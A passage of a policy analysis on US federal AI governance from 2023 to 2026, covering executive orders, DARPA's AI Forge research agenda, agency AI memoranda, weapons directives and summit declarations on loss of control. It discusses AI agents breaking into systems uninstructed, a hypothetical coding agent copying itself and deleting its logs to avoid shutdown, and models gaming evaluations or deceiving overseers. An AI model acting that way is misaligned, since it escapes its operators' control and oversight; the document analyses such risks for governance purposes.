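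At the end of September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its mandate has barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes the three risks that Lutnick named in 2025 and, as he did, limits the search for covert behaviour to adversaries' systems.

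### Executive Order 14409 and cyber capability

The order on frontier models that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 narrowed the list of dangers further. Section 3 creates the category of a "covered frontier model" and defines it by one kind of ability:

| | Dual-use foundation model, 2023 | Covered frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control, as examples | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
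| Who decides whether a model qualifies | Not specified | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Method | Computing power triggered the reports | Classified benchmark |
| What the developer must do | Report on training, security and tests | Nothing; it may offer access |

This category would exclude a model that could help design a nerve agent but was poor at hacking, as well as one whose only dangerous skill was deceiving its overseers. The benchmark might still identify some models capable of escaping control, because breaking into servers can help a system spread, as it did in Palisade's experiments. But a cyber benchmark cannot show whether a model would attack anything without being told to.

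Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. This access period comes before the release to those partners, not the public release, so the government could see a model well before most customers do. The partners would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

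The order moved the leading role from NIST to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which design the framework and only have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the repairs.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", expressly including people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The instruction covers an employee who orders an agent to break into a rival's database. It is less clear what prosecutors should do about an agent that breaks in on its own initiative, because no person has used it for that purpose.

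Officials had until 1 August 2026 to set the threshold and design the framework. The broader description quoted by the Center for American Progress has no risk category for deception or autonomy. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it tests for anything besides cyberattacks.

### The export-control action against Anthropic

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet in the same month Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Commerce later eased the block on Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press.

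The two positions are legally compatible because Section 3(c) limits what officials can do under that section of the order but does not affect Commerce's powers under export-control law. A developer that declines to join the voluntary framework could therefore still lose the ability to sell a model.

Export controls also apply to a model's destination or user, which suits a concern about who might obtain a dangerous capability. They can stop a misbehaving model only by keeping people from using it, and they do not restrict copies the developer runs on its own servers in the United States.

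### Uninstructed actions in federal documents, September to December 2026

Autonomous misbehaviour returned to White House policy because of a series of incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety measures to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI faces a class action over the hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the system's autonomy does not excuse the company.

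At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reported that the companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. In the Action Plan, by contrast, CAISI was to evaluate alignment in the sense of agreement with Chinese propaganda. The companies' controls are also meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

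The new promise covers what models do, whether or not anyone tells them to, whereas the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 covered whether a model was able to copy itself. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties. TechSpot noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

In early December the White House published dates for the promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing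 their work.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

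The definition closely fits the hypothetical coding agent. It excludes hijacking, which CAISI had spent a year measuring, because a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions. Unlike the third example in Order 14110, the definition makes clear who is evading control.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. In the invented case, the company would watch for unexpected activity and secure its monitors. It would preserve the evidence, shut the copies down and check that its containment worked before letting the agent resume. It would then inform the affected cloud providers and the government. The company could take these steps without first establishing that the agent tends to misbehave, which is difficult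 to measure. However, the steps help only once the company has an agent running.

Part of this work stems from the Action Plan's passage on systems that fail. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, cites the plan as the reason it was written. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", and proposes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

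The government's guidance on testing models in advance has not changed in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that CAISSI released on 24 November, is about how much a model helps its user.

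## Interpretability, control and robustness as federal research priorities

The July 2025 Action Plan's testing programme covers weapons, cyberattacks and foreign interference. Its research section starts from a different problem, the limited understanding of how the most advanced models work. The White House wrote that technologists know how large language models work "at a high level" but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

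The practical reason given for these priorities is that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence, national security or other work "where lives are at stake". Breaking Defense, a trade publication, remarked that such systems are arguably hard to trust even when the stakes are lower. The same reasoning applies to accidents and autonomous misbehaviour, because a company cannot rely on a coding agent that might delete a live database by mistake or one that might delete its own logs to avoid a shutdown.

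The White House made three recommendations:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) should lead a programme on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.
- The next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, should give priority to the same three subjects.
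- Several departments should organise a "hackathon" in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

### Three terms and two meanings of control

The Action Plan does not define its terms. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the resulting programme, does:

- Interpretability is the science of making an AI system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people.
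- AI control is a set of techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent".
- Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while somebody deliberately attacks it.

Alignment researchers often use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to get around its restrictions. The Action Plan better supports the broad meaning, in which a system does what its operators want and they can correct it when it doesn't. The White House was worried about unpredictable systems and did not mention systems that resist correction. The House Science Committee explained the term as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", which fits both meanings. "Use control", in the hackathon recommendation, probably has a different meaning, such as limiting who can use a system and for what, which would mainly prevent misuse.

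DARPA's agenda covers both meanings. Its definition is broad, but one of its research challenges is to build secure sandboxes (closed environments for running agents) on the assumption that the agent inside "may not be inherently trustworthy".

### The overlap with alignment research

The Action Plan does not suggest that an AI system might pursue aims of its own. But a method for finding out why a military model mistook a truck for a tank could also help show why a model lied to its developers. DARPA made the connection much more explicit when it turned the White House's three subjects into fifteen research challenges:

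| Problem in alignment research | DARPA's version |
|---|---|
| The training objective does not capture what people want | "Goal misspecification" |
| The system learns a different goal from the intended one | "Goal misgeneralization" and "internal misalignment" |
| The system behaves differently when it recognises a test | Evaluations that agents cannot "game" |
| The system deceives its overseers | Red-teaming for "deception and goal drift" |
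| The system's account of its reasons is false | Automated explanations with continuous checks |
| People must judge work that they could not do themselves | Ways to evaluate AI scientists that surpass human experts |

DARPA described internal misalignment as when "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". This is very close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, and the Action Plan has nothing like it. DARPA also described an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and sandboxes to stop it from doing physical or digital harm.

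DARPA's definition of goal misgeneralisation is less satisfactory. It describes a learned capability that worked in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. An agent trained to collect a coin could still move around perfectly well, though; it had learned the wrong goal. Under DARPA's wording, a team could propose a more reliable image-recognition system without studying goals.

The interpretability challenges concern the difference between correlation and cause. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a coding agent's model that is usually active when the agent deletes files. The pattern might cause the deletions or merely accompany them. If suppressing the pattern stops the deletions, the researchers have evidence that it causes them. DARPA wants methods that support such causal claims and predict how a model will behave under stress.

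Another challenge covers failures that emerge only after many steps, in models that investigators cannot look inside. DARPA asked for tools that monitor an agent continuously and keep verifiable records of its actions. Such records could preserve the evidence that the hypothetical coding agent destroyed by deleting its logs.

On control, DARPA's first challenge is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. This would be a good safeguard against accidents. For example, an agent unsure whether a database was live would ask before deleting it. The safeguard might do less about the agent that copied itself to finish a job, because that agent could have been entirely confident that copying itself would work. To ask first in that case, a model would also have to be unsure whether its engineers would approve.

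The robustness challenges again focus on attackers. They include poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants hidden behaviour by manipulating a very small number of files, and groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over some members. They also include systems that keep learning after deployment. DARPA held that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and asked mainly for defences against attackers who corrupt the learning. But such a system can also drift from its operators' intentions without an attacker, and the results of tests done before deployment may then no longer apply.

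### Earlier federal research language

Federal interest in this research predates the Action Plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, which the Biden administration published in May 2023, made the safety and security of AI systems one of its nine strategies.

Executive Order 14110, issued five months later, focused on evaluation. NSM-25, issued in October 2024, was closer to the Action Plan. It directed defence, intelligence and science agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and named interpretability as a possible topic.

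The Action Plan's research section names technical fields and justifies them by the need to use AI in dangerous work, without using the phrase "AI safety". A university team studying the internal workings of language models could have proposed much the same project under either NSM-25 or the Action Plan, so the amount of funding probably matters more to researchers than the change of language.

In September 2025 the White House repeated the priorities in a memo to agency heads on research spending. According to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025), the memo listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", as well as adversarial robustness. The long list also included quantum science, nuclear energy and space exploration.

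### AI Forge

Work on DARPA's AI Forge programme became visible in January 2026, when eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research challenges. DARPA launched the programme on 1 June with its agenda and a call for universities to describe their expertise. Nearly 130 responded, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*.

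Universities lead the projects, while AI companies and government agencies help set the agenda. In its call to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher" and lasting up to a year, but gave no total for the programme. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that each first-round project is limited to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing costs.

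Each university could submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. The proposal's lead researcher had to be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. Foreign researchers could take other roles after a government check. The teams are expected to release their results under open licences so that companies and researchers outside the programme can use them.

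Even ten projects at the first-round limit would cost only $15 million. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that NSF is investing $380 million in a network of automated laboratories, which the same plan had recommended. The $15 million excludes the computing power and model access that AI Forge provides, which could be of considerable value to university teams.

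By August 2026 the first round of applications had closed, and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. It is unclear whether DARPA has made any awards since. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out nine challenges for the second round and adds a fourth area, "AI Assurance", which covers whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. One of the new control challenges is to "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". This brings the programme closer to a central worry among alignment researchers, that AI systems could carry out research, including AI research, faster than people can supervise it.

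CAISI is a partner in AI Forge, but its other work has different priorities. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the adoption of American AI, competition with China and protection of American AI from adversaries. The focus area closest to this research was support for "secure deployment". The renamed centre's published mandate does not mention interpretability or control either.

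### The research plan, the hackathon and the House hearing

The other two recommendations have produced fewer visible results. The government had already asked for advice on a new national research plan before the Action Plan came out. That consultation closed on 29 May 2025, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The government wanted advice on how to rewrite the 2023 plan to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI", and the new version was to cover the next three to five years. The White House does not appear to have published the new plan by December 2026. It is also unclear whether the hackathon took place.

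On 14 January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the Action Plan. The House Science Committee's briefing for the hearing summarised the recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness in one sentence. It cited new spending in other parts of the plan's innovation programme, such as $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for open AI models for science, but reported no progress on this recommendation. It mentioned only the April 2025 request for advice on the national research plan.

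The Wilson Center reports that Kratsios told the committee that the White House was coordinating the work across government. He summarised the plan as three priorities, which did not include research on understanding and controlling AI: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

The Wilson Center also checked progress on all 103 of the plan's recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It judged seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public information. Most of the evidence of progress was documents such as guidance, requests for information and calls for proposals. AI Forge was at a similar stage that month.

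NSF's wider budget shows little sign of a surge in AI funding. For fiscal year 2026, NSF requested $284.5 million for AI in its computing directorate, about 17% less than the $342.2 million in its 2024 plan. It asked to increase AI funding in biology from $20 million to $50 million. These figures cover all AI research, and Congress sets the final amounts, so they do not show how much NSF spends on interpretability or control.

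### Research without duties on developers

The Action Plan arguably does more for alignment than the order Trump revoked. Biden's order named evasion of human control as a danger but gave nobody the job of studying it. The Action Plan does not name this danger, but it led to a programme in which researchers can study deception, misaligned goals and ways to contain untrustworthy agents. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, calls the programme's work "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

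Policy groups also welcomed the research section. Joe O'Brien of IAPS called it "great to see" and asked for more work on subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between AI agents. AI Forge later included a challenge on groups of agents, though only on defending them against attackers. In *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, the advocacy group ARI placed the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan.

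Public money is most useful for research that companies have little reason to pay for. CNAS (2025) made this case in June, a month before the Action Plan, urging federal agencies to fund high-risk research on robustness and interpretability. DARPA likewise argued that industry neglects problems specific to national security because they offer no immediate commercial return. The argument is more convincing for some problems than others. AI companies have little commercial reason to stop an agent from leaking information between levels of military classification, but they already need their coding agents to follow customers' intentions.

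Critics argue that research goals achieve little without enough money or any obligation on the companies that build the models. A panel reported in AEI's *A deep dive into the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's ambition but warned of inadequate funding, a shortage of technical staff in government and poorly coordinated agencies. The size of the AI Forge awards gives some support to the concern about funding.

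The lack of obligations is harder to fix with a larger budget. If a university team found a reliable way to detect deception, nothing in the Action Plan would require a developer to use it or report the results. CNAS (2025) warned in November that voluntary information-sharing by AI companies was already running into difficulties and would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly. Biden's reporting duty had at least required companies to share certain test results.

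The two approaches could have worked together, since better methods would have made the reports more informative. With only the research in place, developers decide whether to adopt its results. They will also have to wait for those results, because the AI Forge projects run for 12 months and none was active in August 2026. The first are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027.

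## Unintended behaviour in the rules for the government's own AI

The research DARPA is funding will take time to reach the AI systems that federal agencies already use. The rules for those systems deal more directly with unintended behaviour. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most civilian uses, a Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons, and presidential memoranda cover other military and intelligence systems.

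### Civilian agencies

On 28 March 2024, Biden's budget director issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which attached duties to two kinds of AI use. AI is "safety-impacting" if it takes actions, or provides a principal basis for decisions, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information. It is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. An appendix lists uses that are presumed to qualify, such as controlling dams, controlling robots and diagnosing patients.

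Trump's budget director replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". The new definition leaves out the environment but otherwise covers much the same ground, and the required practices are also similar:

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
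| Independent review | Of the impact assessment and test results | Of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and new tests at least yearly | Continuous, with periodic tests and human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies actions that AI may not take without extra oversight | Must be suitable for the use |
| Fail-safe | Required where people cannot step in immediately | Required "when practicable" and consistent with existing agency practices |
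| When to stop | Agency has not followed the practices, or cannot reduce the risk enough | Much the same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Suppose an agency uses AI to run a water treatment plant, and the system starts opening valves at the wrong times. Monitoring should reveal the problem, a fail-safe should limit the damage, and the agency should stop using the system if it cannot fix the problem. None of these steps requires first establishing whether the cause was a software fault or a goal the system had wrongly learned.

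Vought's version is better suited to unexpected behaviour in one respect, because it requires monitoring that can detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes to a system after deployment. Young's version used almost the same words, but only about monitoring for discrimination.

Both memoranda list seven factors that can create or worsen risks, including unreliable outputs, unsuitable tasks and manipulation by an adversary. One factor includes outputs that help people cause harm deliberately, which is a form of misuse. None of the seven describes a system that works towards something its operators do not want. But the memoranda cover risks even when people cannot easily tell that the AI has acted, for example because it "silently declines to take an action". These risks would include some attempts by an AI to evade oversight, as well as accidental faults.

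The hypothetical coding agent that copied itself could still fall outside both sets of practices. If a federal agency had asked it to speed up an ordinary program overnight, the job would probably not have counted as high-impact, though the same job on air traffic control software probably would have. The classification depends mainly on the work an agency gives the AI, so it can miss a system that does something dangerous during a routine task.

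An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Neither memorandum covers AI used as part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what the Trump administration kept. The Federation of American Scientists also finds similarities between the two memoranda but calls the newer approach more flexible and agency-driven. Both descriptions fit, because agencies still have to test, monitor and, if necessary, switch off high-impact AI, but they have more room to decide how.

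### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

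One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines a failure as any loss of intended function or inability to perform "as intended or designed". It lists causes including human error, coding mistakes, enemy interference and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

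These definitions concern the result, whatever goal the system was pursuing. If an armed drone destroyed a friendly truck, it might have mistaken the truck for an enemy launcher, or learned in training that hitting more vehicles earned a higher score. The first case would be an accident and the second would involve misalignment, but both would be unintended engagements.

The directive sets requirements for several stages of a weapon's life:

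- Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input.
- Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy that adapts, and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".
- Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, the department must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
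- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.
- Later changes to the weapon or its surroundings may require new tests.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by intercepting incoming attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

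The directive's most important limit for today's AI agents is its scope, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Its testing and shutdown requirements would not apply to a military hacking agent that broke into the wrong company's servers.

### The framework issued with NSM-25

The Biden administration published a framework for national security uses of AI alongside NSM-25 in October 2024. It prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions critical to a president's orders to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI for other high-impact purposes if they assessed the risks, tested the AI and kept people in charge.

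One of those high-impact uses resembled the self-replication item in the 2023 voluntary commitments. It was malicious software that let AI, without human oversight, spread by itself or rewrite code in ways that risked unintended operation. The framework treated this as a hazard of a tool that an agency had chosen to build, and did not address whether an ordinary model might start spreading on its own.

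The framework governed what agencies did with AI, whereas the tests that NSM-25 assigned to AISI concerned what new commercial models could do.

### NSPM-11

Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The White House now requires national security agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliable AI performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robust AI maintains a level of performance under varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for.

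Steerability and controllability (being able to shape a system's behaviour and correct it) are more directly relevant to autonomous misbehaviour than reliability and robustness are. A reliable and robust agent might finish every job in difficult conditions while hiding how it did so.

The requirement applies to all AI that these agencies adopt, without a high-impact threshold, so it would cover a coding agent doing routine work. But the memorandum does not specify how agencies should measure the four qualities or how much of each is enough. It requires "rigorous" testing and leaves the details to further documents:

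| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Updated Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 |
| Policy on AI in national security systems, as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate | 3 September 2026 |
| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 |
| Risk management strategy and baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods of testing and evaluation | 3 October 2026 |

Until these documents are ready, agencies have a broad goal and their own existing rules. Some details may stay secret because the testing methods can be classified. Under the memorandum, agencies must also prioritise research on the four qualities, subject to available funding.

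### The overdue weapons directive

The White House gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A drone that ignored an order to return would clearly not meet that requirement. The phrase could also be aimed at suppliers, because NSPM-11 is meant to stop them from disabling or altering military AI without approval.

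The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive seems to remain in force. The department has also been reorganising its drone forces. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

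Commentators expected changes of different sizes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing definitions. The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover both the drone or missile and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The broader definition would help because a dangerous error may start in software that has no weapon attached.

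Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11 with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would especially hinder the detection of unintended behaviour, which may appear only after many hours in unusual conditions. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

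### Speed and caution

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a critique of NSPM-11 as a whole, describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's objections were mainly about civil liberties.

The administration argues that speed and control are compatible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* promises the armed forces the most advanced AI systems "while ensuring their responsible use", and says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is favourable and highlights the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical experts.

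As critics say, NSPM-11 replaced specific prohibitions and procedures with general aims. But those aims include steerability and controllability, so the administration still addresses unintended behaviour. Whether agencies end up with weaker safeguards depends largely on the follow-up documents.

### Duties on agencies and duties on developers

All these rules bind the government as a user of AI. They do not require developers to test models, report on them or delay their release. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies even NSM-25, which also dealt with the testing of commercial models, as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector.

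Suppose a company trains a new model and uses it internally for three months before selling it to the Army. If the model copies itself without permission during that time, the company has no duty under any of these rules. NSPM-11's requirements apply to the model only once the Army or another national security agency adopts it. By contrast, Executive Order 14110's reporting duty applied before release, while Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary access.

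The rules also classify AI by how it is used, and do not define any kind of model as dangerous in itself. The same model could be high-impact when it helps decide who receives benefits and exempt from the minimum practices when it summarises meetings. This makes sense for many accidents, because a mistake in a summary usually does less harm than one in a benefits decision. It works less well for a model that might deceive its overseers, because that tendency could be present in every use.

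M-24-10 came closest to connecting the two approaches. It encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, to require adequate safeguards and the results of testing for risks such as "deceptive outputs". This was advice about contracts, so a developer could avoid the conditions by not selling to the government. M-25-21 omits the passage.

Contracts can still put pressure on suppliers. Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's principles to become contract requirements. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which could include a company that kept supplying AI its users could not control. The pressure may be considerable, because in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight leading companies' AI on its classified networks.

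A civilian agency may have no access to the code, weights or training data of the model it is buying. In that case, M-25-21 allows it to test the model by sending it questions and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back.

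## The US position on loss of control at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

While writing these domestic rules, US officials also negotiated joint statements at international AI summits. The United States joined the statements from Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, both of which describe loss of control more plainly than most American policy documents of the time. It refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025.

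These statements are non-binding political declarations. Governments agree the wording jointly, so a country's endorsement shows that it accepted the text, but not that it asked for any particular phrase. Speeches are better evidence of what American officials wanted to emphasise.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that substantial risks from the most capable AI models might arise from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said either could cause serious or even catastrophic harm.

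Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The third example in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, on evading human control, leaves open whether a person or the AI system does the evading. The Bletchley Declaration is clearer, because its wording on control covers only unintended problems, and a person who uses a model to escape oversight does so on purpose. Unlike the order's example, the declaration also does not require deception. If a coding agent copied itself openly and its engineers could not stop the copies, the case would fit the declaration better than the order.

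In the Bletchley Declaration, governments said they were "especially concerned" about misuse and loss of control in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Most of the work under Biden's order was also in these two fields, and almost all of it dealt with misuse. The declaration's wording would also cover a model that broke into other companies' servers without being told to.

The Bletchley Declaration made few demands of developers or governments. It encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". The signatories, including the United States, resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks, develop policies and testing tools, and support an international research network. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so the United States did not break its commitments by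 not assigning an agency to study models that evade control.

Little public evidence shows which government wanted the passage on control. The British government later told the UK Parliament that those attending had found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They had seen demonstrations by Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and a discussion paper on the risks. This account suggests that the hosts put loss of control on the agenda, but it is their own summary of a meeting with many participants and does not single out the American delegation.

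### Harris's speech in London

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley. On the summit's opening day, she gave a separate speech at the US Embassy in London. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen on the Vice President's and Second* (Allen, 2023) had announced it as a major policy speech on the administration's vision for AI.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described two dangers that people often call the "existential threats of AI", then argued that harms already happening could feel just as existential to the people affected:

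| Harris's example | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale | Misuse |
| Biological weapons designed with AI | Misuse |
| A faulty algorithm removes an older person from a healthcare plan | Accident |
| An abusive partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs | Misuse |
| Biased facial recognition leads to a young father's wrongful imprisonment | Accident |
| A flood of false information makes it hard to tell fact from fiction | Mostly misuse |

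None of the six is autonomous misbehaviour. The omission is most noticeable in the first two, because loss of control is one of the main reasons some AI researchers talk about human extinction. Harris treated existential threats as things people would do with AI.

Harris defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole, which is broad enough to cover loss of control. Her speech lasted only about a quarter of an hour, but even a short summary could easily have covered both misuse and unintended issues of control, as the UK government's press release on the declaration did.

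Harris announced the creation of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the same speech and said that the administration intended its domestic policies to be "a model for global policy". However, the international text was already clearer on loss of control than the domestic text.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced four main documents:

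- Leaders issued the Seoul Declaration. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they supported work to create or expand AI safety institutes.
- Ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed an annex on scientific cooperation, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).
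- Ministers from 27 countries, again including the United States, and a representative of the European Union issued a longer statement on the second day.
- Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has the most specific wording on loss of control that the United States accepted at any of the three summits. It describes two possible sources of severe risk. The first is a model's ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval.

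The hypothetical coding agent closely fits this description. The reference to approval also shows that the ministers were not thinking only of a criminal who orders an agent to spread.

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 and the definition in Executive Order 14110 both concern only what a model can do. The ministers went further by including propensity. They described replication with the same phrase METR's researchers had used five months earlier.

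The ministerial statement does not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although they were central to American policy before and after the summit. The ministers wrote of the need to prevent "the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents, and wanted developers to build in safeguards such as the capacity for human oversight. The statement gives evasion of oversight about as much prominence as weapons.

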